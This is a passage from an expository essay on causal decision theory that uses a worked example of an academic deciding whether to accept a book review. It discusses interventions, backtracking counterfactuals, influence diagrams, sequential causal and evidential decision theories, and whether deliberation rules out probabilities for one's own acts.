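The order of interventions in a causal model matters if one sets the same variable twice. Applying do(A=1) and then do(A=0) leaves A at 0, and the reverse order leaves it at 1. The second intervention changes what the academic is supposing. It does not represent him changing his mind during the week. If he accepts on Monday and withdraws on Wednesday, the model needs a separate variable for the withdrawal, and interventions on the two variables give the same result in either order, as with any two distinct variables.

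Order also matters when what the academic does depends on what he finds out. Bjorndahl and Halpern give the example of ringing a doorbell and ringing again if nobody answers. The initial state of the world determines the result of a test made at the start, but it may not determine the result of a later test, which can depend on what the agent has done in between. The academic might decide to accept, see whether he has a first page by Wednesday, and withdraw if he hasn't. He cannot run Wednesday's test before accepting. His plan is also a rule for acting rather than a list of values, so evaluating it takes more than setting two variables.

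*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines an action as an intervention paired with the variables whose values the agent will then see. The agent updates her beliefs about which causal model is correct before she acts again, so what she learns depends on what she did. In one of the paper's examples, the members of a tribe perform a ritual before every dawn because they think the sun would not otherwise rise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise is consistent with their beliefs. The academic has a similar problem. He will find out on Friday whether he is diligent if he accepts, but not if he declines, because then there will be no review whatever his character.

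### Time's arrow and backtracking

In all these calculations, changing the academic's action leaves his earlier character unchanged. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, found the same asymmetry in ordinary judgement. If he were typing different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow. He thought one could invent an answer about whether yesterday would also have been different, but not one that is clearly true. A backtracking counterfactual reasons from a supposed event to something earlier. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, summarises Lewis's position as the view that such counterfactuals are usually false if the earlier event didn't happen, while many forward-looking ones are true. For instance, if one dropped a glass now, it would hit the ground.

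Lewis did not make this asymmetry part of the definition of a counterfactual. He hoped to derive it from his standards of closeness and contingent facts about our world. As in Jocasta's case, the past stays as it was until a small violation of the laws, which Lewis called a "miracle", leads to the supposed act. He allowed a short transition before the act, since a match a foot from the striking surface has to travel there before it can be struck. If the academic had written his review, he would have put it off until perhaps Thursday evening, when a small miracle would have made him sit down at his desk.

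The causal model also leaves his character unchanged, but for a different reason. An intervention affects only variables downstream of it, and no arrow runs from Friday's writing to his character. The dates of the variables do not matter. Thursday's weather comes after Monday's answer, but intervening on the answer does not change the weather either. If a modeller drew an arrow from a later variable to an earlier one, intervening on the later one could change the past. The procedure does not explain why arrows in fact run from earlier to later.

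People sometimes backtrack. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses an example from Frank Jackson in which you stand on top of a tall building with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped there would be a net, and you would live. Neither of us seems to have said anything false. The usual explanation is that I hold fixed the lack of a net, while you hold fixed your lack of a death wish.

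Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalize the second kind of reasoning by keeping every equation and letting the outside factors differ from their actual values. Suppose again that the academic accepted and didn't write. If he had written, then by W = A × S he would have been diligent. The result is worth 10, as it was with the intervention, but S has changed from 0 to 1.

Often, though, more than one change to the outside factors would make the supposition true, and the answer depends on which changes count as small. Suppose the academic declined, and we ask about the case in which he accepted. If his character carries over and only his mood is drawn afresh, he is diligent with probability 0.036/0.162, or about 0.22, and the expected value is 2.2. If his character is also drawn afresh, ignoring what actually happened, the probability is 2/3 and the expected value is 6.67. The interventional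 expected value was 0.87. Some suppositions have no backtracking answer, such as the academic declining and still writing the review, because the original equations rule them out.

Backtracking counterfactuals also bear on the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think it natural to require that the outside factors have the same overall distribution in the supposed and actual worlds. If they do, and no evidence is in yet, the backtracking answer to "what if I accept?" is the ordinary conditional one, 6.67, so an academic who backtracks on Monday will agree with the evidential theorist.

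They also prove that backtracking counterfactuals cannot always distinguish one causal structure from another. If two variables always have the same value, the backtracking answers are the same whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what an act would bring about, though an evidential theorist may not mind. It matters less for diagnosis, where we can sensibly ask "What would have had to be different for him to write the review?" and answer that his character would have had to be different.

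Psychologists have found that people use both backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals. In a 2013 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and others, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, while most did not when asked about its effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, who cite this study, regard the two kinds as suited to different tasks. Halpern and Pass show that a closest-world model can accommodate either kind, since holding the outside factors at their actual values rules out backtracking.

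### Control and fatalism

A fatalist may object that if the equations and outside factors already settle whether the academic will write the review on Friday, his deliberation on Monday seems pointless. In *Timeless Control* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that the fatalist confuses controlling an event with changing it.

His example is a lamp that is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02 because someone flips the switch at 7:01. The lamp has changed, but its state at 7:02 has not. For that state to change, there would have to be a second time dimension, a "meta-time", in which the lamp's state at 7:02 could first be off and later be on. The same problem would then arise for each moment of meta-time, and so on without end. If control meant changing what happens at a given time, nobody could control anything, whether or not determinism is true.

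On Yudkowsky's account, controlling a dated event means being among the causes that determine it. The person at the switch determines that the lamp is on at 7:02. From one time to another, she can change what would happen if nobody interfered, just as someone who stops a rolling rock changes where it would come to rest. W likewise has one value in the academic's week, so if he accepts and writes, he makes it 1 rather than changing it from 0 to 1.

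Yudkowsky suggests that fatalists have the wrong causal graph in mind, one in which Determinism fixed both the choice and its outcome at the beginning of time, with no arrow from the choice to the outcome. We can build such a model for the review case by replacing W = A × S with an equation that leaves out his answer, and keeping everything else the same. In the new equation, he writes if and only if he is diligent and his mood number is below 0.9. A diligent man accepts exactly when his mood number is below 0.9, so the two models agree in every context. They give the same probabilities and even the same backtracking counterfactuals.

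The two models give different predictions only under intervention. If we set do(A=0), so that the academic declines the invitation, the original model gives no chance of a review, while the fatalist's model gives a probability of 0.36 that one appears on Friday. The outside factors determine everything in both models, so determinism is no reason to prefer the fatalist's. The fatalist needs a further argument that declining would make no difference to whether the academic writes the review, and for invitations to review books this is plainly false.

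This answers a fatalist who argues that choices are useless because the future is settled. It is less effective against someone who says that the academic could not have chosen differently. Yudkowsky replies by comparing the past with the future. Suppose that at 6:30 you rescue three children from a fire. By 7:30 nothing can alter the rescue, but nobody concludes that you weren't free when you did it. Yudkowsky asks why it should matter that the rescue is just as fixed when viewed from an earlier time. An opponent can answer that the rescue became unalterable because you chose it, whereas under determinism, facts from before your birth settled what you would choose. Yudkowsky leaves the meaning of "could" to a later essay.

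One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people who talk of changing the future mean only that they change what is likely to happen in a future that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky can accept most of this. The likely outcome for Friday may differ between Monday morning and Monday afternoon, which is an ordinary change between two times. Whether Friday exists yet is a separate, metaphysical question.

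In the review case, the fatalist is right that a dilatory academic's answer on Monday makes no difference to whether he writes, since W is 0 whether he accepts or declines. But W is 0 because of his character, not because the future is fixed. His answer still matters, because declining is worth 5 and accepting is worth 0. To get the 10, he would have to set W itself.

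## Plans that cover several decisions

The academic plans to accept the review and to withdraw if he has no first page by Wednesday. This plan is a policy, a rule that specifies what to do at each decision given whatever information he might have then.

To evaluate it, we can let Friday's writing follow its equation and add two variables to the model. The numbers are again purely illustrative.

- B is whether he has begun, meaning that he has a first page by Wednesday. If he accepts, he has one with probability 0.5 if he is diligent, and never if he is dilatory.
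- D is whether he withdraws on Wednesday. Withdrawing is worth 4, one less than declining on Monday, because the editor has lost two days.

Friday's equation becomes W = A × S × (1 − D), so if a diligent man has accepted, he writes the review unless he withdraws.

### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts draw problems like this as influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed in the 1970s. In these diagrams, ovals are chance nodes, for variables the agent does not choose (here S, B and W). Rectangles are decision nodes (A and D), and the diamond is the value node (V).

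In an influence diagram, an arrow into a chance node or the value node shows what that node depends on, as in a causal graph, but an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when he decides. The academic looks at his desk before deciding whether to withdraw, so an arrow runs from B to D. The arrow from his character to his answer must be removed, because it would mean that he knows on Monday whether he is diligent. Without it, the diagram cannot show that diligent men accept more often than dilatory ones.

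Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, extend causal models similarly. They think the classic framework lacks the temporal elements and decision nodes that planning needs, so they assign a time to each variable and add a node for each decision to act. An intervention can set these decision nodes.

Standard influence diagrams also assume no-forgetting, which means that at each decision the agent remembers all his earlier decisions and everything he knew when he made them. He can then find the best policy by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first.

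1. Suppose he has accepted and has a first page on Wednesday. He must be diligent, so carrying on is worth 10 and withdrawing is worth 4. He should carry on.
2. Suppose he has accepted and has no first page. The probability of being diligent with no page is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of being dilatory with no page is 0.6. He is therefore diligent with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Carrying on is worth 2.5, so he should withdraw for 4.
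3. On Monday, he expects a first page with probability 0.2 if he accepts. Accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, while declining is worth 5. He should accept.

The chance to withdraw has changed Monday's answer, since accepting without it was worth only 4. The calculation solves Wednesday's decision before Monday's and doesn't use the current date, so it produces the same complete policy whether he does it on Monday or a year in advance.

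People forget things, and so do organisations when their members don't pass on what they know. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson introduced limited-memory influence diagrams in 2001 to represent such cases. These diagrams drop the no-forgetting rule, so at each decision the agent knows only the values of the variables with arrows into it. If the academic does not look at his desk, or looks and then forgets what he saw, the arrow from B to D disappears. He must then either withdraw in every case or carry on in every case. Each option is worth 4, so he should decline on Monday, which is worth 5.

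Without no-forgetting, there may be no decision that backward induction can solve first. Suppose that by Wednesday the academic has forgotten what he answered. The probability that he has a review to withdraw from then depends on his rule for Monday, so he cannot settle Wednesday's rule first. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method instead improves one decision rule at a time while holding the others fixed. In some diagrams, it can stop at a policy that changing two rules together would improve but changing any one rule would not. Each decision still has its own node, so an agent who has forgotten everything else knows which decision he is making.

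### Policies as interventions

An influence diagram and a causal model can represent the same policy. Tian (2012), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, treats Dawid's switches for interventions as decision nodes. Besides staying idle or fixing an act's value, a switch can have two further kinds of setting:

- a conditional intervention, which sets the act to g(c), where c is what the agent has observed and g is the rule he follows;
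- a random intervention, which draws the act from a chosen distribution that may also depend on c.

A policy is therefore a conditional intervention at each decision. On the graph, we remove the arrows into the act and draw a new arrow to it from each variable the rule uses. None of these variables can be an effect of the act, since the agent has to know their values before acting.

To find the distribution of outcomes under a policy, let X₁, …, Xₙ be the acts in order, let Lₖ be what the agent observes after act k − 1 and before act k, and let Y be the outcome. If σ is the policy, then

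P(y; σ) = Σ P(y | all l, all x) × ∏ P(lₖ | l₁, …, lₖ₋₁, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) × ∏ P(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, l₁, …, lₖ; σ),

where the sum runs over all the possible acts and observations. This is the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986. The first two parts describe how the world responds, and they stay the same whatever the policy. The last part comes from the policy itself. For a definite rule it is 1 if the rule prescribes the act and 0 if it does not.

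The academic can apply the formula to "accept, and withdraw if there is no first page", treating his character as an early variable that the rule ignores. He gets 10 if he is diligent and has a first page, 4 if he is diligent and has none, and 4 if he is dilatory. The expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.2, as before.

### Learning from other people's choices

The academic knows the probabilities in his model. Estimating them from records of other people's actions is harder, because whatever led those people to act may also have affected the outcomes. In *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013, first published in 1995), Pearl and Robins give a test for when the records are enough.

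In their main example, doctors give AIDS patients the drug bactrim twice. The first doctor bases the dose (X₁) on the patient's history of a type of pneumonia, but nobody records this history. The second doctor bases the second dose (X₂) on the first dose and on whether the pneumonia has come back (Z). Doctors can treat the pneumonia, so it does not itself affect survival (Y), but it is a sign of the patient's underlying immune status, which does. The goal is to predict what would happen to a new patient who received two doses fixed in advance.

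Simply looking at past patients who received those doses would be misleading, because the second dose is evidence about the pneumonia, and so about immune status. The usual remedy is to compare patients who are alike in the confounding variable, but the first dose affects the pneumonia, so holding the pneumonia fixed would hide part of the first dose's effect.

Pearl and Robins solve this by going through the acts in order and testing each one on its own graph, which they alter in two ways.

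- They remove the arrows out of Xₖ, so that any remaining link between Xₖ and the outcome is not an effect of Xₖ.
- They remove the arrows into every later act, because the plan will set those acts.

The test conditions on earlier acts instead of removing the arrows into them. An act Xₖ passes if there is a set of observed variables, not affected by Xₖ, that makes Xₖ independent of the outcome, given the earlier acts and the variables chosen at earlier steps. If every act passes, the records are enough to evaluate the plan.

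In the bactrim example, the first dose passes without any further variables. It is still linked to survival through the patient's earlier history, the pneumonia and immune status, but the pneumonia is a common effect of the other two and blocks the link as long as nobody conditions on it. The second dose fails at first, because the second doctor looked at the pneumonia, which depends on immune status. Conditioning on the pneumonia fixes this, and is now legitimate because the pneumonia came before the second dose. The result is

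P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ P(y | z, x₁, x₂) × P(z | x₁),

with the sum over values of z. Looking only at patients who happened to receive both doses would weight the cases by P(z | x₁, x₂) instead, which lets the second doctor's choice count as evidence.

The test treats earlier and later acts differently because of how its proof works. The proof starts with a probability in which every act is an intervention and replaces the interventions with ordinary observations one at a time, from first to last. By step k, the earlier acts have become observations and are conditioned on, while the later acts are still interventions and have no incoming arrows. Each step therefore has earlier and later acts, but k is not the agent's present, since the test runs through every value of k and can be applied to records of patients who died decades ago.

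Passing the test shows that the records are enough, but they may be enough even when the test fails. A badly chosen set of variables at one step can also make a later step impossible. Pearl and Robins show that this never happens if each set is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do.

The review case fails at the first step. A dean who has records of who accepted and what resulted, but not of who was diligent, will find that accepting is worth 6.67 on average. Diligence affects both the answer and the writing, and she has no variable from before Monday that could separate them.

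Tian shows that policies can be harder to evaluate from records than fixed plans. He uses a graph from Pearl and Robins with two acts and an observation between them. The records are enough to evaluate a plan that fixes both acts, but not a policy that bases the second act on the observation. Evaluating such a policy requires knowing how often each observation would occur if the planner set the first act. This can't be estimated from the records because a hidden cause affects both the first act and the observation.

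In July 2026, Ghosh applied the test to recordings of several agents acting together in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. A model trained on such recordings might learn that a car accelerates because the car beside it moves, when both drivers are responding to a green light. Ghosh adds an average over what the other agents do at the same moment, and mixes random acts into the demonstrations so that the agents' intentions no longer fully determine what they do. Ghosh's version of the graph surgery removes arrows into earlier acts and out of later ones, which does not match the steps in Pearl and Robins's proof.

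### Three ways to evaluate a sequence

An influence diagram assigns no probability to the agent's own acts. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) study an agent that has such probabilities in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They are interested in artificial agents that are part of the environment they act on, so an act can both influence the environment and be evidence about it.

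In their model, the environment has a hidden state s. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which is whatever it observes, with utility u(eₜ). If hₜ is the history of actions and percepts before step t, the agent's beliefs μ have the form

μ(s, history) = μ(s) × ∏ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) × μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ).

In the review case, s is the academic's character and the first action is his answer, which is acceptance with probability 0.9 or 0.3. Every action must have positive probability, because otherwise the agent could not condition on taking it.

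The agent cares about its total utility up to a fixed final step. The value of a policy is recursive:

V(hₜ) = Σ P(eₜ) × (u(eₜ) + V(hₜ₊₁)),

with the sum over possible next percepts. Everitt and colleagues require the policy to choose the best action after every history, by the agent's own calculation at that point. This makes it time-consistent, so that an agent who reaches a later step still wants to do what it planned. Their theories differ only in how they calculate P(eₜ).

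- Action-evidential theory conditions on the next action: μ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ).
- Policy-evidential theory conditions on the next action and the rest of the policy: μ(eₜ | hₜ, πₜ, …, πₘ), where m is the final step.
- Causal theory intervenes on the next action: μ(eₜ | hₜ, do(aₜ)).

Everitt and colleagues prove in three steps that a fourth theory, intervening on the whole policy, would give the same prediction for the next percept.

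1. Intervening on every action from t to m removes all the factors μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) for those steps. The probability of the percepts eₜ, …, eₘ is then Σ μ(s | hₜ) × μ(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ) × … × μ(eₘ | s, hₘ, aₘ), summing over s, with each action taken from the policy.
2. To get the probability of eₜ alone, add up over all the later percepts. For any given history, the probabilities of the last percept add up to 1, so its factor disappears. The same is then true of the percept before it, and so on back to step t + 1.
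3. What remains is Σ μ(s | hₜ) × μ(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ), which is the prediction from intervening on aₜ alone.

Conditioning keeps the factors for later actions. These factors depend on the hidden state, so an agent's future actions can be evidence about what it will see next.

Everitt and colleagues show how the theories differ with an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It can see a doctor, who cures it, but the visit lowers its utility by 4. If it skips the doctor and has the parasite, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill. If it is healthy, it always meets a kitten. An infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten raises utility by 1, and being ill lowers it by 10.

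Both evidential theories advise against petting, because petting would be evidence of infection. Suppose the agent skips the doctor and doesn't pet any kitten it meets. On the action-evidential theory, it falls ill without meeting a kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/5. If it meets one and doesn't pet it, the probability that it is infected drops to 1/21. The value of skipping the doctor is 2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.29, so the agent should see the doctor. The policy-evidential agent counts its whole policy as evidence from the start, including that it won't pet a kitten. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten to 10/31, and the value of skipping the doctor is −110/31, or about −3.55.

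| Theory | Probability of falling ill at once | Value of skipping the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | 2/5 | −4.29 | Sees the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | 10/31 | −3.55 | Skips the doctor |
| Causal | 2/5 | −4.4 | Sees the doctor |

Everitt and colleagues report the causal agent's choice but not its value, which is −4.4 under their definition. The agent would pet any kitten it met, because petting doesn't cause the parasite.

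The policy-evidential result depends on how the calculation treats cases where no kitten appears. The policy still specifies a second action in these cases, even though the agent has nothing left to decide, and the calculation gives that action a probability of 1/2. This halves the weight of the cases in which the agent falls ill immediately. If the action had probability 1 instead, the same formula would make skipping the doctor worth −5.12, and the agent would go. The example works better if we treat "would not pet a kitten" as a disposition that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy agents have. The agent is then infected with probability 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2.

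The causal theory depends on a different modelling choice, which is how much of the uncertainty to put in the hidden state. One can rewrite any of these models with a single hidden state and move all the uncertainty into the percepts. This doesn't affect the evidential theories, but it makes the causal theory agree with the action-evidential one, because actions can no longer be evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues say there is still no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. They think we should judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get, and they conclude that neither approach is the final answer, since causal agents do worse in their versions of Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do worse in the problem with the kittens.

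### When t works as "now"

The causal theory's prediction, written out in full, is

μ(eₜ | hₜ, do(aₜ)) = Σ μ(s | hₜ) × μ(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ).

The formula conditions on the history hₜ, which includes all the agent's earlier actions, and intervenes only on the current action. When the academic considers accepting on Monday, his probability of being diligent stays at 0.4. By Tuesday, his acceptance is part of the history, and the probability is 2/3. The variable for his answer and its equation are the same on both days, but t has moved from 1 to 2. The index t, whose value nothing in μ determines, therefore works as a "now" that separates the actions that count as evidence from the one the agent is choosing.

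In the kitten example this made no difference, because infected and healthy agents were equally likely to skip the doctor. In the review case it misleads the academic. Suppose he has accepted and has no first page on Wednesday. The probability that he is diligent, accepts and has no page is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the probability that he is dilatory, accepts and has no page is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so he is diligent with probability 1/2. Carrying on is worth 5 and withdrawing is worth 4, so he will carry on.

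On Monday, the theory uses these Wednesday values to evaluate accepting. He has a 0.2 probability of a first page, after which carrying on is worth 10, and a 0.8 probability of no page, after which it is worth 5. Accepting is therefore worth 6, so he accepts. But under an intervention on the whole policy, accepting and never withdrawing is worth only 4, which is less than declining. The Monday calculation uses a probability of 0.4 to predict whether he will have a page, but a probability based on 2/3 to work out what having no page means. The equivalence proof does not prevent this because it covers only the next percept, and here the value arrives one step later.

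### Whether past acts are evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) treats an agent's own past acts as interventions. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An agent learns a model from watching the expert, then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. If the agent conditions on its choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked, because the expert would have chosen that box only if the prize were there. The paper calls this a delusion. If the agent instead treats its choice as an intervention, the probability stays at 1/2 until it opens the box.

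Writing θ for the hidden factor, a for the agent's act and o for what it observes afterwards, the two treatments are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The second leaves out the probability of the act itself, so the agent can still learn from what its act leads to, but not from the fact that it acted.

| What the academic knows | Probability of diligence, past act as evidence | Probability of diligence, past act as intervention |
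|---|---|---|
| He has accepted | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| He has accepted and has no first page | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| He has accepted and has a first page | 1 | 1 |

Without a first page, he should carry on according to the middle column but withdraw according to the right-hand one. With a first page, he knows that he is diligent, so it no longer matters how he treats his acceptance. Ortega and colleagues say more generally that the two treatments agree if the agent knows the hidden factor, and nearly agree if its observations are informative enough. The treatments also agree if no hidden factor affects both the acts and what follows.

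Ortega and colleagues also simulated an agent playing a five-armed slot machine for twenty rounds, using a model of an expert who usually chose the best arm. When the agent conditioned on its own past choices, it mostly ended up on the wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated those choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the reason for the difference is clear enough. The first agent mistook its own early guesses for expert advice. Ortega and colleagues think a language model can make the same mistake when it treats its own text as if a knowledgeable person had written it.

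The right treatment depends on what produced the act. The factor P(a | θ) describes a particular way of choosing. In the box example, the expert chose knowing where the prize was. The agent doesn't know this, so the factor does not describe the agent's choice, and the agent should leave it out. If the academic accepted because a coin landed heads, he should leave out the 0.9 and 0.3 for the same reason, and his probability that he is diligent should stay at 0.4.

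If he answered in the way the model describes, he should include them. He doesn't know his character, but it can still influence him, for instance by making the work seem easier or the deadline further away. His colleague would then be right to raise her probability to 2/3 when she hears that he has accepted, and he has no good reason to ignore the same evidence. But if he accepted only because he had calculated that the policy was worth 5.2, a dilatory man with the same numbers would have accepted too, so he learns nothing about his character from accepting. The figures of 0.9 and 0.3 would then describe academics who decide in some other way.

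Consistency favours treating the academic's past answer as an intervention, because he will then withdraw on Wednesday when he has no first page, as he planned on Monday. If he treats it as evidence, he will carry on, and on Monday he may doubt that he will stick to the plan. But consistency does not make 0.4 the right probability. If his character did influence his answer, half of the academics in his position on Wednesday are diligent, and carrying on gets them an average of 5, compared with 4 for withdrawing.

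The treatments also differ in what the academic needs t for. If he conditions on past acts and intervenes on the current one, he must know which decision he has reached to know how to treat each act. If he intervenes on all of them, he treats Monday's answer the same way before and after he gives it, and needs t only to keep track of what he has observed.

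## Probabilities for one's own acts

The academic's model gives a probability of 0.54 that he accepts on Monday and 0.36 that he writes the review on Friday. When he evaluates accepting by intervention, he treats these two acts differently. Written out in full, the value of do(A=1) is

Σ P(s) × P(w | A=1, s) × V(1, w),

where the sum runs over his possible characters s and over whether he writes, w. The intervention deleted the factor for his answer, P(A | S). If diligent men accepted with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, accepting would still be worth 4. The factor for his writing remains. If diligent men who accept wrote their reviews only 80% of the time, accepting would be worth 3.2. To decide on Monday, then, he needs a forecast of what he will do on Friday but no forecast of what he will do on Monday.

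Conditioning on an act, unlike intervening on it, requires the act to have positive probability. An academic who is certain that he will decline therefore cannot calculate the expected value conditional on accepting. He can still apply do(A=1), because the equations for writing and for the value of the result cover every value of A, including values that never occur.

So an agent who intervenes does not need a probability for his present act. Some philosophers go further and hold that he cannot or should not have one while he deliberates.

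### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". He meant that while someone is choosing, his choice is not evidence to him about the past, though it may be to other people or to himself later. On this view, the academic's colleague can treat his acceptance as evidence of diligence, and so can the academic on Tuesday, but the academic cannot do so on Monday, while he is deciding. The causal theory of Everitt and colleagues follows the same rule.

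The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the general idea in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not give any of his options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that he gives them no probabilities at all.

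Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977. He thought almost anyone would find it absurd for a person to have probabilities for things under his own control. His simplest argument is that such probabilities serve no purpose, since a decision maker picks the act he likes best, however probable it is. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees. He calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation is concerned, but does not claim that an agent who assigns them contradicts himself.

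### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi also argue from bets. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the price at which he would either buy or sell a bet on it, and divide it by the prize. If he thinks rain has a probability of 0.54, his fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains is 54p.

Spohn noticed that betting ratios don't measure probabilities for one's own acts. Suppose somebody offers the academic a bet that he will accept the invitation, with stakes in the same units as his results. Without the bet, accepting is worth 4 and declining 5, so he needs a net gain of more than 1 to prefer accepting. A bet that costs 10 and pays 12 gives him a gain of 2, so he buys it and accepts. A bet that costs 1 and pays 1.2 has the same ratio, but the gain is only 0.2, so he turns it down and declines. Whether he bets depends on the gain, not the ratio, so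 no ratio can serve as his probability.

Rabinowicz replies that the academic should buy the first bet only if he is sure that he would then accept. If he is sure of this because he is sure of his own rationality, he will also be sure which option he is going to take, and the weak thesis forbids that. One can repair the argument by supposing only that the offer makes accepting more likely, and so changes the probability it was meant to measure. But offering the academic a bet on what he does next month would also change what he is likely to do then, so this version implies that he can have no probabilities for that either, which few people want to say.

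Levi's version of the argument combines the bet and the act into a single option. Suppose a bet on declining costs exactly as much as it pays. "Take the bet and decline" is then worth 5, the same as declining without the bet and more than accepting. The academic should therefore be willing to pay the full prize, which puts his betting rate for declining at 1. If betting rates are probabilities, he is certain that he will decline. By the weak thesis, accepting is then no longer one of his options, and the rule that favored declining excludes no available option. Levi wants principles of choice that sometimes do exclude one, so he gives up probabilities for the agent's own acts.

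Rabinowicz argues that an academic may be willing to bet that he will decline an offer and then decline it, without being willing to make the bet alone. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he would be unwise to accelerate if he had any doubt that he would swerve. The bet can at best return its price, so it is a bad one for an academic who might accept the offer after all. Levi answers that the agent can have no such doubts in this example, because "bet and decline" is by hypothesis a single option that he controls. Levi adds that if the bet were really a separate option, the agent would not be deliberating about the act.

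Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, finds a different gap. An agent who is certain that he will choose rationally may still be deliberating to find out what the rational choice is. Hájek also rejects the link between probabilities and betting rates, and not only for acts. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying.

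Rabinowicz reaches the same conclusion about betting rates, but he finds one arrangement that would reveal the academic's probability. The academic agrees to trade a bet that pays 100 if he accepts, without knowing whether he will have to buy it or sell it. At a price of 50, buying is worth 54 − 50 = 4 to him and selling is worth −4. If he looks to the worse case, he will agree only at a price of 54, where both are worth 0. Because he has no idea which side of the bet he will be on, agreeing gives him no extra reason to accept or to decline. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain, so the method is of little practical use, but it does give a probability for one's present act some connection with betting. Spohn and Levi are right that ordinary bets cannot measure such a probability, but it follows that the probability does not exist only if ordinary bets must be able to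 measure every probability.

### What else the ban would exclude

That leaves Spohn's argument that these probabilities have no use. The truncated factorisation partly supports him, since it deletes the only factor that gives the academic's answer a probability. Rabinowicz thinks such probabilities could still be useful before the calculation starts. If the academic thinks it very unlikely that he will accept, and accepting doesn't look attractive, he can avoid thinking hard about it.

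A more serious difficulty is that probabilities are connected, so that a gap in one place produces gaps elsewhere. Rabinowicz gives a formula for recovering the probability of an act A from the probability of any event E that depends on it probabilistically:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Let E be the event that the academic is diligent. His probability for E is 0.4 overall, 0.67 given that he accepts and 0.09 given that he declines. With the unrounded figures, the formula gives a probability of 0.54 that he accepts. If he isn't allowed a probability for accepting, he must give up at least one of the other three numbers. He can't give up the 0.4, because it is needed to evaluate do(A=1). Hájek therefore thinks causal decision theory needs probabilities for acts, at least whenever the agent takes his acts to be correlated with how outcomes depend on them.

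Levi accepts the consequence. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's probabilities for the prediction would fix his probabilities for his own choice in the same way, so Levi concludes that it isn't a proper decision problem. A causal modeller has a less drastic option. While the academic deliberates, he can use the model in which the intervention has removed the arrow between character and answer. In that model his diligence has a probability of 0.4 whatever he does, so the denominator of the formula is zero and the formula doesn't determine how likely he is to accept. Dawid's regime variable allows the same thing, since the switch that sets the academic's answer has no probability of its own. However, both approaches require the academic to set aside what he knows about how character affects answers for as long as he deliberates.

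Hájek objects to this kind of forgetting. Someone who idly wonders on Sunday whether he will have red or white wine on Monday may give each a probability of one half. On the strong thesis, he loses these probabilities when he starts to deliberate and regains them when he has finished, though he has learned nothing that would justify either change. Hájek also thinks that an agent has all the evidence about his own choice that an onlooker has, including his past record, and may notice a slight leaning that nobody else can detect.

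### Looking through the question

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis against Hájek, who calls it "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences" (DARC). They think such gaps in credence are ordinary. In their example, the detective Miss Marple was 75% confident at lunchtime that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and she has no new figure yet. An agent who is still deciding what to do is between credences about his own act in the same way.

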